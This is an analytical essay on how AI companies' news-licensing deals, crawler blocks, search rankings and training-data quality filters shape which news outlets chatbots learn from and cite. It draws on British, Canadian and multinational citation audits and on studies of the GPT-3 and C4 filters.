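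The deals also lean towards English-language publishers. Siri AI works in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but 20 of Apple's 21 named partners come from English-speaking countries, and the other is South Korea's Chosun Daily. This may change when Apple adds the other publishers it has promised. The assistant is also not yet available on iPhones in the European Union, so Apple has one less reason to sign French or Spanish newspapers. Google has gone furthest beyond English-speaking countries. Its pilot programme of December 2025 includes Folha in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina, Kompas in Indonesia and The Times of India, although Press Gazette reports that these are commercial partnerships rather than licences.

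A publisher may have no deal with an AI company because it refused the terms or was never approached, rather than because the company turned it away. The New York Times sued OpenAI after nine months of negotiation and, as Columbia Journalism Review notes, later licensed its work to Amazon. CNN is suing Perplexity after the two failed to agree on terms, but it has contracts with Meta and Apple. The reason a publisher is missing makes little difference to someone asking a model a question, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to widen the range of sources, because a publisher that refused would need a better offer, not just a first one.

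The deals do not appear to systematically favour liberal outlets. Meta's list includes CNN and USA Today, but also Fox News, Newsmax, The Daily Caller, The Washington Examiner and, through News Corp, the New York Post. A December 2025 report carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA described Meta's first partners as "mainstream and conservative-leaning". No American outlet on the list is as openly progressive as The Daily Caller is conservative, so on American politics Meta's selection is either balanced or leans right. Apple has deals with Newsmax and Britain's Telegraph as well as the Guardian. OpenAI's deals cover the Guardian and Vox Media on the left, and the New York Post, The Sun and The Australian on the right.

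The American outlets furthest to the left on Press Gazette's list, The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet and the publisher of Mother Jones, are there only because they sued. The evidence therefore fits a preference for large, established publishers, to which Meta has added several conservative ones, and does not support a general tilt towards either party. Meta (2026) says that its partnerships let the assistant draw on "more diverse content sources", which is a reasonable description of the list. But a list shows only which outlets an assistant may use, not how often it uses them. Even with both Fox News and CNN on the list, nearly every answer could come from one of them.

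### Whether a licence changes what a model knows

Canada provided a rough test of whether models need licences to learn the news. In March 2026 no Canadian news organisation had a deal comparable to those in the United States and Britain, and five of the largest, including the public broadcaster CBC, were suing OpenAI. (Three of the five, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the Toronto Star, have since joined Apple's list.) *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined how much Canadian news the models had learned anyway.

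Researchers at McGill University in Montreal took the two most prominent English-language stories and the most prominent French-language one for each day from January 2024 to mid-February 2026, 2,267 stories in all. A language model turned each headline into a question that left out the outlet's name. With web search switched off, the researchers put the questions to eight models, a cheap one and a flagship one from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. For stories within a model's training window, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge of the story. Of those answers, 92% mentioned no source.

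A fluent model can generate plausible text about a news story it was not trained on, so Bridgman and Owen used each model's cutoff, the date its training text ends, as a control. The cheap ChatGPT model had a cutoff of May 2024. It could have been trained on reports of a gold robbery at Toronto's airport that April, but not on reports of the Bank of Canada's interest rate cut that June. If a model does well on stories before its cutoff and badly on later ones, training is the most likely explanation.

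The control also shows that the 74% is too high. When Bridgman and Owen asked about the June rate cut, the cheap ChatGPT model confidently replied that the bank had held rates steady. Such answers often counted as partial knowledge because they discussed the right topic in detail. The model scored 89% on stories from before its cutoff and 72% on stories from after it, which could not have been in its training data. Its advantage from training was therefore nearer 17 percentage points than 89. xAI's cheap Grok model scored 90% and 68%. Anthropic's cheap Claude model, which usually declined to guess, scored 32% and 7%, so its 32% is more trustworthy than the other models' higher scores.

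Accuracy gives a cleaner comparison, and it shows that the models had learned a good deal of Canadian news. Among answers that showed knowledge of stories from before the cutoff, the cheap models were accurate 37% of the time and the flagship models 48%. For stories after the cutoff, accuracy was 11% and 7%. Counting all answers about the earlier stories, including those that showed no knowledge, lowers the earlier figures to roughly 28% and 36%, still well above the later ones.

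The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because a language model graded the answers. When Bridgman and Owen had a second model grade them, the two models agreed only moderately on accuracy (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some questions also gave away part of the answer. One asked what had happened with Air Canada's punctuality "that made it rank last in North America", and a model could have repeated that phrase with some padding. But this problem affects stories from both before and after the cutoff, so it raises the scores without explaining the drop.

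The audit cannot establish where the models' information about the news came from. The cutoff rules out texts published after it, but does not distinguish among those published before it. A model that can explain why Rachel Notley stepped down as leader of Alberta's New Democrats may have been trained on the Globe and Mail's report, a news agency's version of it on an American site, her Wikipedia entry or a party press release. The choice of stories makes the source harder to identify, because Bridgman and Owen ranked them partly by how many outlets had covered them, and a widely covered story appears in many texts. They think Canadian journalism is the most plausible main source for such domestic news, and they are probably right, since most of the other accounts derive from it. They did not test local stories, such as a strike at one parcel depot covered by one newspaper, which would give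 much better evidence of which texts a model had been trained on.

A model can learn a country's main news without a licence from any of its large publishers. The audit had no comparable set of stories from licensed publishers, so it can't show whether licences add anything. A training licence should matter most for text that an AI company could not otherwise get, such as AP reports from 1985 that nobody had put on the open web, or articles behind a paywall that crawlers respect. For a prominent story from last year, a licence is more likely to change the company's legal position than what the model learns.

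Bridgman and Owen's audit also tested retrieval by turning on web search and asking the four cheap models about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026, after every model's cutoff. The answers covered at least some of an article's distinctive reporting 70% of the time for free outlets and 64% for outlets with paywalls, a difference that could be due to chance. The models sometimes cited the paywalled page itself, but more often they found the same news elsewhere. In a small check, the consumer version of Claude found facts that the Toronto Star had reported about a cancelled block of flats at a shopping mall, and credited them to Toronto Life, which is free to read.

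An assistant without a licence can often report what a paywalled newspaper found by using another outlet's rewrite of the story. Depending on the rewrite, the assistant's account may lose the newspaper's framing, the people it quoted and the details it stressed. If no other outlet has covered the story, there may be nothing to retrieve, in which case the assistant can tell the user about it only with a display licence.

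## Which news outlets chatbots cite

Researchers study how often chatbots rely on particular outlets, licensed or not, by asking the chatbots questions and counting the links to each outlet. These counts are evidence about what chatbots retrieve when they answer, but not about what text they were trained on.

### The British audit

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, ran such a count in October and November 2025 and published it in *AI's got news for you* (2026). It put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and examined more than 2,500 links. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. Tobitt (2026) explains in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that IPPR counted links within the text of an answer and left out those listed at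 the bottom, which may have contributed nothing. News outlets made up about 40% of the sources and government websites 23%.

ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times came next. It used the Telegraph in 4% of answers, GB News in 3% and the Sun in 1%, and it never used the Daily Mail or the BBC. Yet the BBC, Mail Online and the Guardian accounted for most of the time that 3,400 people tracked for a month in 2017 spent reading news on computers, according to the Reuters Institute's *Mapping Online News Discovery for Computer Users in the UK*.

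With only 100 questions, the difference between the Telegraph's 4% and the Sun's 1% means little. The Guardian's 58% could be off by about ten points in either direction from sampling error alone, and an outlet missing from all 100 answers could still appear in three of the next hundred. But the gap between the Guardian and the Telegraph is too wide to be due to chance. A bigger worry is that the figures may be out of date, because IPPR warns that AI sourcing "can change overnight".

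The percentages so far are shares of answers. One answer can cite several outlets, so these shares can add up to more than 100, and squaring them to get a concentration index would produce nonsense. The index needs each outlet's share of all links to news publishers, which Tobitt also gives:

| Tool | Most-cited outlet | Answers that cite it | Its share of news links | That share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
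| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% | 729 |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% | 1,369 |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 1,681 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 961 |

(The AI Overviews row rests on 61 answers, because Google produced no overview for the other 39 questions.)

The Guardian appeared in slightly fewer of Gemini's answers than ChatGPT's, a difference well within sampling error, but it made up a clearly larger share of Gemini's links. This may be because Gemini linked to fewer other outlets, or to several Guardian pages in the same answer.

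### How the concentration compares with older media

The last column of the table is a lower bound on the HHI, the sum of all the squared shares. The Guardian alone contributes 729 points on ChatGPT and 1,369 on Gemini. Dividing 10,000 by those figures shows that ChatGPT's news links are at least as concentrated as if about 14 outlets shared them equally, and Gemini's as if about seven did.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated a concentration index for each AI tool from IPPR's figures for its top ten outlets. He compared these with British figures from 2017 for television viewing, weekly newspaper circulation, and online news reached directly or through search, aggregators and social media. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these.

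People now ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine, so the comparison with search matters most. Nielsen and Fletcher (2022) found in *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals* that people who went straight to news sites mostly went to a few big ones, while visits through search, social media and aggregators were spread much more widely. A move from search to chatbots could concentrate people's attention on fewer outlets again.

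Nielsen warns that the 2017 data and the AI data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 data record what people read, while the AI data record what tools displayed in reply to a researcher's prompts. Nobody knows how many British users ask questions like IPPR's, or how many would open the links. The small sample is a lesser problem, because although chance inflates a concentration index when there are few links, it adds only about 35 points with roughly 250 news links per tool.

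Each index also covers only one tool. If the four tools had equal numbers of users, the BBC's overall share of news links would be 18%, and it would contribute 324 points to a combined index instead of the 1,681 it contributes on AI Overviews. Someone who consults several tools therefore gets more variety than any single index suggests, though someone who uses only ChatGPT does not.

### Deals, crawler blocks and search rankings

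The Guardian, which is at the top of ChatGPT's list of cited outlets, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. A deal could lead ChatGPT to cite a publisher more by giving it access to pages the publisher otherwise blocks, or by moving the publisher up the ranking. It could also have no effect, because AI companies sign large, well-known publishers, and a search engine would probably rank many of those highly anyway.

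British outlets only partly fit the theory. The Financial Times, which has a deal with OpenAI, came fourth. National Technology News' *The Guardian strikes content partnership with OpenAI to expand journalism reach* notes that the Sun's owner, News Corp, also has a deal. But ChatGPT used the Sun in only one answer out of 100.

Gemini's citations are even harder to explain by deals. In October and November 2025, 37% of Gemini's news links went to the Guardian, but Google didn't announce its AI partnership with the newspaper until December. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* describes that partnership as a trial of new features in Google News, such as AI summaries on publishers' pages there. *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) names four organisations that supply real-time information to Gemini, including AP but not the Guardian.

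Google's payments to the Guardian can't explain why Gemini favoured it, because Google paid the Guardian's competitors too. The Guardian joined the British version of News Showcase, a scheme under which Google pays publishers for content, in July 2022. *Guardian takes Google cash and signs up to News Showcase* (Ponsford, 2022) put the deal at more than £5 million a year. By March 2023, every publisher of a national British newspaper had joined, including the Daily Mail's, according to *Mail publisher DMGT signs deal with Google to join News Showcase* (Turvill, 2023).

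The Guardian may have an unannounced deal with Google. In *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, Buttle wrote in October 2025 that Google was already pursuing AI licences "secretively". Unless the Guardian has such a deal, the Gemini result suggests that a newspaper can dominate an assistant's news links without an AI licence.

A better explanation for the BBC's absence is that it blocks AI crawlers. OpenAI told City AM (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*) that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News to stay out of ChatGPT's answers. Google's products offer something close to an experiment, because its opt-out covered Gemini but not AI Overviews. The BBC got no links from Gemini and 41% of the news links in AI Overviews. Google made both products, so a general preference for or against the BBC can't explain the difference.

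Such blocks are only requests, and Perplexity gave the BBC 31% of its news links even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawler. Tobitt reports that the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. According to Tobitt, Perplexity blamed outside suppliers and said it had tightened its agreements with them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites the firm TollBit, which found that 30% of AI crawlers' page fetches in late 2025 went against a site's robots.txt.

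For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. GPT-5 still chose the right option 85% of the time and Claude 90%, though both would do worse without options to choose from. Losing access to the BBC may therefore reduce a chatbot's accuracy only slightly, because other outlets usually report the same facts. The study did not measure how it affects the framing of answers.

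Suzgun and colleagues attribute the BBC's absence from ChatGPT in the British audit to licensing agreements. The contrast between Google's two products suggests that the cause was instead the BBC blocking AI crawlers, though blocking and licensing are connected. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) estimates that about 80% of top news publishers were blocking AI crawlers in 2023. An AI company that respects those blocks has fewer outlets to cite, and a licence is one way to regain access.

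Paywalls probably matter too. The Guardian lets everyone read its articles, a policy that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits with helping to attract record donations. A retrieval system can read these articles in full, while the Telegraph's paywall may hide most of its text. But paywalls can't explain why ChatGPT rarely cited the Sun and the Mail, most of whose articles are free, or why it often cited the heavily paywalled Financial Times.

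The remaining possible explanation is search rankings. If the search engine behind a chatbot ranks the Guardian above the Sun for most questions, the chatbot will tend to cite the Guardian more often. Researchers could test this by putting IPPR's 100 questions to an ordinary search engine and comparing its top results with the chatbots' links.

### Stronger evidence that OpenAI's deals matter

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations in answers from 12 AI search models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers came from 24,069 conversations between March and May 2025 on a website where people ask a question, see answers from two models and choose the better one. News outlets received 9% of the citations. People who visit a site to compare chatbots may not be typical users.

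OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to AP. Their 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of their news citations, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Summing the squared shares in Yang's list of top outlets gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, of about 800 for OpenAI and no more than about 125 for Google or Perplexity.

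Those last figures are far below the British audit's minimum of 1,369 for Gemini. Much of the gap comes from how each researcher defined the market. Yang pooled questions from many countries and languages, so the leading Indian, Chinese and American outlets each get a small share of the total, even if one of them dominates the answers people see in its own country.

Yang himself measured concentration with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when every cited outlet gets the same number of citations, towards 1, when one outlet gets nearly all of them. The index can mislead about pluralism because it can rise when a chatbot cites more outlets. If a chatbot cites two outlets ten times each, its Gini index is 0. If it also cites eight small outlets once each, the index rises to 0.51 because the citations are less equal, although the HHI falls from 5,000 to about 2,650. Similarly, Perplexity scored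 0.77 and Google's models 0.69, partly because Perplexity cited 1,430 different news outlets and Google's models cited 881.

Yang's lists can also be used to compare citations with licensing deals, although he didn't use them that way. Ten of the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most belong to publishers with OpenAI deals, not counting AP, whose 2023 deal was for training: the Financial Times, Axios, Time, El País, its sister paper AS, The Atlantic, TechRadar, Le Monde, the Guardian and Business Insider. Together they got 27% of OpenAI's news citations. Only TechRadar is also in Google's top 20, and only TechRadar and Business Insider are in Perplexity's. The Financial Times got 7.0% of OpenAI's news citations and Axios 6.7%. Each must have got less than 1% from Google and from Perplexity, because a 1% share would have put it on their lists.

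The Financial Times's fame can't explain that gap, because the paper was just as famous when people put questions to Google's models. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's deals led its models to cite its partners more often. The lists don't show how the deals did this. OpenAI may have ranked its partners higher, or it may have had access to articles that its competitors didn't.

### What the vendors' figures add

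The largest dataset on the subject comes from OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell tools to public relations teams. Their *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. ChatGPT cited news pages from OpenAI's partners an average of 10.2 times each, 48% more than pages from publishers without a deal, which it cited 6.9 times each.

Across all seven platforms in the study, OpenAI's partners had an advantage of 46%, so much of the 48% may come from the kind of publisher that OpenAI signs. The two figures overlap, however, because ChatGPT supplies more than half of these publishers' citations. A cleaner comparison uses publishers that signed only with OpenAI, which got 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT and 45% more on other platforms. Their citation rate relative to unlicensed publishers was therefore about 1.46 times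 as high on ChatGPT as elsewhere. Google and Perplexity did not similarly favour their own partners.

These figures include only pages that at least one platform cited, so they don't show whether a deal gets a page cited at all. Lists of best products, buying guides and reviews drew 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles drew only 5.1%, so any advantage in these figures may not extend to news. OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe their findings as association, not causation.

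TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, measures how often people click the links in chatbot answers. Buttle reported from its data in October 2025 that publishers with OpenAI deals had a clickthrough rate on ChatGPT almost seven times that of other publishers. During 2025, the rate fell from 8.8% to 1.33% for sites with AI deals, according to Digiday, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for sites without them, according to Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). The gap narrowed in absolute terms, but sites with deals still ended the year with about five times the rate of those without.

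A clickthrough rate measures what readers do after the chatbot has displayed a link, so it can't show whether deals raise citations. It is better evidence about how prominently the chatbot displays links. Buttle attributes the extra clicks to large feature boxes that ChatGPT displays for its partners, which resemble the "richer brand expression" in the OpenAI sales deck that leaked in 2024. Readers may also be more likely to click on a name they know, and most publishers with deals are well known.

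### Political lean and reliability

Yang scored each outlet by the politics of the Americans who share it on Twitter, using a panel of more than 1.5 million users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter registrations. Scores run from −1, for an outlet shared only by Democrats, to +1, for one shared only by Republicans. He counted outlets below −1/3 as left-leaning and those above +1/3 as right-leaning.

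| Models | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share | High-quality share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets in the centre band, which by this measure includes The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian. A scale that counted those outlets as left-leaning would find a stronger lean to the left. The scores for El País, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC inflate that lean, because they are based on which Americans share the outlets, which is little evidence of their political position at home. The near-absence of right-leaning outlets is the more reliable finding.

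Whether this is bias depends on what mix of outlets a neutral system would cite. The bias is severe if the standard is equal numbers from left and right, but judging it against the most reliable outlets requires knowing how many of those lean right and trusting whoever rated them. Yang took his quality scores from a combination of several organisations' ratings. By these scores, the models rarely cited poor sources, although the Indiatimes site, which Google's models cited most, fell below his quality threshold.

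Chatbots may have inherited their left lean from search engines. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that the sites in ordinary search results and those in AI answers both leaned left on average, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Crawler blocks should, if anything, have reduced this lean. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 19.6% of left-leaning outlets block OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Fewer outlets of either kind block the crawler that fetches pages for users.

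Some of the evidence for a political lean reflects the choice of questions. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested OpenAI's search models on political claims and found that they tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility scores. But the source they cited most was PolitiFact, the American fact-checking site, which alone accounts for the peak in the scores.

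Iceland is a counterexample to the leftward lean in chatbots' news citations. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that 57% of the Icelandic news citations that researchers could match to a survey went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The researchers call this result exploratory because some of the outlets have few readers. Their system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers. The leftward lean therefore seems to be specific to some countries' media and search results.

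Users don't seem to care about the political lean or quality of the news outlets chatbots cite. In 1,534 of Yang's comparisons, both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, and neither factor had a significant effect on the choice. Longer answers did better. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspaper owners follow their readers' politics because straying from them loses money. AI companies seem to face much less of this pressure over which sources they cite, so they could probably broaden or narrow the range without losing users.

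### Citations and readership in 77 countries

Neither the British audit nor Yang's study compares the outlets that chatbots cite with the outlets that people in the same country read. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, makes this comparison for 77 countries and seven AI systems. He took the owners of 9,761 news sites from Wikipedia and Wikidata and added estimates of each site's traffic. For each country, he calculated concentration (HHI) twice, once from traffic and once from AI citations to the same outlets. He then repeated both calculations with the outlets grouped by owner, counting each country's state-controlled media as a single owner.

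Most of the citation counts come from Ahrefs, a search marketing company that records AI answers to questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes. The table gives the median country's citation index divided by its traffic index, so a value above 1 means that a system's citations are more concentrated than people's reading:

| System | By outlet | By owner | Countries where citations are more concentrated, by outlet |
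|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

The median traffic index by owner among the 42 countries with the best data is 1,715, which is as concentrated as a news market with 5.8 equal owners. Multiplying that index by ChatGPT's ratio gives the concentration of a market with 4.4 equal owners, and multiplying it by Gemini's gives that of one with 3.3.

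Carragher concedes that some of the increase in concentration may be unavoidable because AI systems cite few sources. But giving few links per answer need not raise concentration if the system varies which outlets it links to. Suppose four outlets have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a town's readers, which gives a concentration index of 3,000. If an assistant gave one link per answer and picked the outlet at random in proportion to readership, its index over thousands of answers would still be 3,000. If it linked to the two largest outlets every time, the index would be 5,000.

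The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems also agree with each other more than traffic can explain. Each system's ranking of a country's outlets had a correlation of about 0.51 with their ranking by traffic. If traffic were the only thing two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but they correlated at 0.65. This could be because the systems all depend on search rankings, or because none of them can read certain sites. IPPR found that each tool had its own favourites, which is compatible with Carragher's result because systems can rank most outlets in a similar order and still have different outlets at the top.

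In Carragher's British data, the BBC receives 40% of the traffic to news sites with a known owner, which accounts for 1,600 of the 1,877 points in the country's concentration index. The audit found that the BBC had 41% of the news links in AI Overviews, close to its share of traffic. ChatGPT and Gemini depart from that pattern by linking to the Guardian most often. British online news was already concentrated, but these two assistants give a newspaper the dominant position that the BBC holds in traffic.

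To show what the ratios could mean for regulators, Carragher compares AI Overviews with Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which brought CBS News and CNN under one owner. He estimates that the merger raised the American traffic index by 9.9%. In the extreme case where all search traffic to news sites was distributed in proportion to AI Overviews' citations, the index would rise by 33.3%. But Carragher cites an estimate that people click on only about one AI citation in twenty, and he says he can't yet conclude that traffic will follow citations.

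The owner figures also rest partly on limited data. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites that the AI systems cited have a known owner, and the questions behind the Ahrefs counts are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. In Britain, the dataset includes 54% of the corporate titles in a separate directory but only 9% of the independent titles. Leaving out small owners makes a country's media look more concentrated than it is, but it distorts the ratios less because Carragher computes both indices from the same outlets.

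About 40% of prompts on the website that Yang used for data are not in English. He reports that when people there asked questions in their own country's language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to their country's outlets when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

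The ratio of 1.65 is weaker evidence of a preference for state media than it sounds, because state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of citations that their traffic would predict (1.01 times), while comparable commercial outlets received only 0.61 times theirs. Russia and China supplied 1,726 of the 2,961 citations, and even in Russia the state outlets got less than their traffic share. With only ten countries to compare, Carragher found no statistically reliable preference for state media when he gave each country equal weight. The evidence that the language of the question matters is more convincing. Russian state outlets received 5.3 times as many citations when people asked in Russian as in English, and Chinese state outlets received 2.5 times as many when people asked in Mandarin.

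## Whose writing quality filters keep and discard

Quality filters affect what a model has learned before it retrieves anything. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is the best studied, because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in enough detail for other researchers to copy.

### The GPT-3 filter

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl for quality. As examples of writing they considered good, they used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to distinguish these examples from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The model counts the words on a page, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between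 0 and 1. A page that scores 0.9 has a vocabulary much like that of the good examples, whether or not its content is true.

A strict cut-off would have left only pages that resemble the examples, so the team added an element of chance. For each page, a program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and now and then a large one. It keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the page's score. The team set the distribution's parameter to 9 (a higher value keeps fewer pages). The paper's appendix gives the rule as code for numpy, a software library in which the chance of drawing a number above *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − score in place of *x* gives:

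chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 42% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

After filtering, 570 gigabytes remained, about 1.3% of the original volume. Other developers copied the rule but chose how strictly to apply it. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, set the parameter to 3 and kept 24% of documents. With its classifier, a setting of 9 would have kept 6%.

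OpenAI also gave the good examples extra weight in training. GPT-3 trained on each part of its enlarged WebText collection 2.9 times on average, and on each part of the filtered Common Crawl text 0.44 times. A page Reddit users had liked therefore counted more than six times as much as a page of the same length that had only passed the filter.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used an open copy of WebText to study what such a collection contains. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most documents, about 1.5% each, followed by The Washington Post, The New York Times and Reuters. Just 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. Two of the newsrooms that British chatbots link to most therefore helped define good writing for a filter built years earlier.

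### A test on school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because pupils everywhere write in roughly the same genre, and public statistics describe where they live. The writers are amateurs, however, and the newspapers are not a random sample because they all used the same website template. The researchers measured which texts the filter would favour, but did not train a language model on the filtered text.

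They averaged the scores for each newspaper and ran a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. To see the size of the effects, compare a small school in a poor rural district with a large one in a rich suburb:

| Difference at the second school | Effect on its average score |
|---|---|
| Rural share of the population 50 points lower | +3.5 points |
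| Share of adults with degrees 40 points higher | +2.4 points |
| Home values four times as high | +2.0 points |
| Four times as many pupils | +1.2 points |
| All four together | about +9 points |

If an article from the rural school scores 0.30 and one from the suburban school scores 0.39, the filter has about a 0.8% chance of keeping the rural article and a 1.4% chance of keeping the suburban one. If each school published the same number of articles with these scores, the filter would keep roughly 16 from the suburban school for every 10 from the rural one.

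This is only a rough guide, because the filter works on individual articles and the regression uses averages. Suppose nine of a newspaper's ten articles score 0.25 and the tenth scores 0.75. The average is still 0.30, but the filter would keep about 1.9% of the newspaper's articles, because the high-scoring article is much more likely to be kept than the others.

The regression also has an R-squared of only 0.14, so these characteristics together explain 14% of the variation between schools. A school's location and wealth are therefore poor predictors of its newspaper's score, though the weak tilt can add up when a filter applies it to a whole web crawl.

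Subject and style matter more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, as much as all the differences between the two schools combined. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Such preferences could affect whose account of the parcel depot strike enters the corpus. Suppose a sorter posts 300 words that begin "We walked out on Monday", while a newspaper runs 1,200 words in the third person. Nobody has shown that the coefficients for school opinion pieces apply to such texts, but if they did, the newspaper's report would score about 0.23 higher. If the sorter's post scored 0.30, the report would be nearly four times as likely to enter the corpus.

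### Scores and factual reliability

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter also removes unreliable news, a benefit that might justify losing the sorter's post. They scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high.

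The sample was large enough for this non-significant result to rule out anything but a tiny difference between the two groups. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a difference of at most about two percentage points between the shares of the two groups scoring above any given cut-off.

The likely reason is that unreliable outlets write like reliable ones. They too publish long, third-person articles about presidents and elections, and a classifier that counts words gives those articles high scores. The comparison shows that the filter was no substitute for a reliability rating, but it can't show how the filter treats false articles specifically. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable site also carries football results and accurate agency stories.

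The filter's scores also had little to do with other measures of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam and found only a weak correlation (0.12) with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher on the filter than essays on the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both amateur fan fiction and prize-winning non-fiction.

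This kind of filter still removes spam and menus, and training on less of both may make a model's answers more accurate. But that improvement doesn't depend on favoring writing from suburban schools over writing from rural ones.

### C4's list of forbidden words

Google took a cruder approach for C4, the Common Crawl corpus on which it trained its T5 model. One rule dropped every page that contained any word on a published list of mostly sexual terms. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a 2021 study of the corpus by Dodge and colleagues found that such lists also suppress non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers.

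The list had a large effect on text in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in which "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to find documents in this variety in C4 and a version of C4 made without the list. Their counts imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier labelled African American Language, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604.

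The second percentage is less certain than it looks, because the classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents it had picked out and found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The list also removed some offensive text, as Google intended. When the same readers judged texts that did contain African American Language, they found more stereotypes and unsuitable material in the version without the list. However, their agreement about which texts those were was barely better than chance.

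Word lists and quality classifiers can have opposite effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of people listed in the database Wikidata each filter removed. "Postcolonial" in their table covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

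| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, partly because it targets pornography. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation that word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often. The two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. These figures cover the famous people mentioned in the text and don't directly measure who wrote it.

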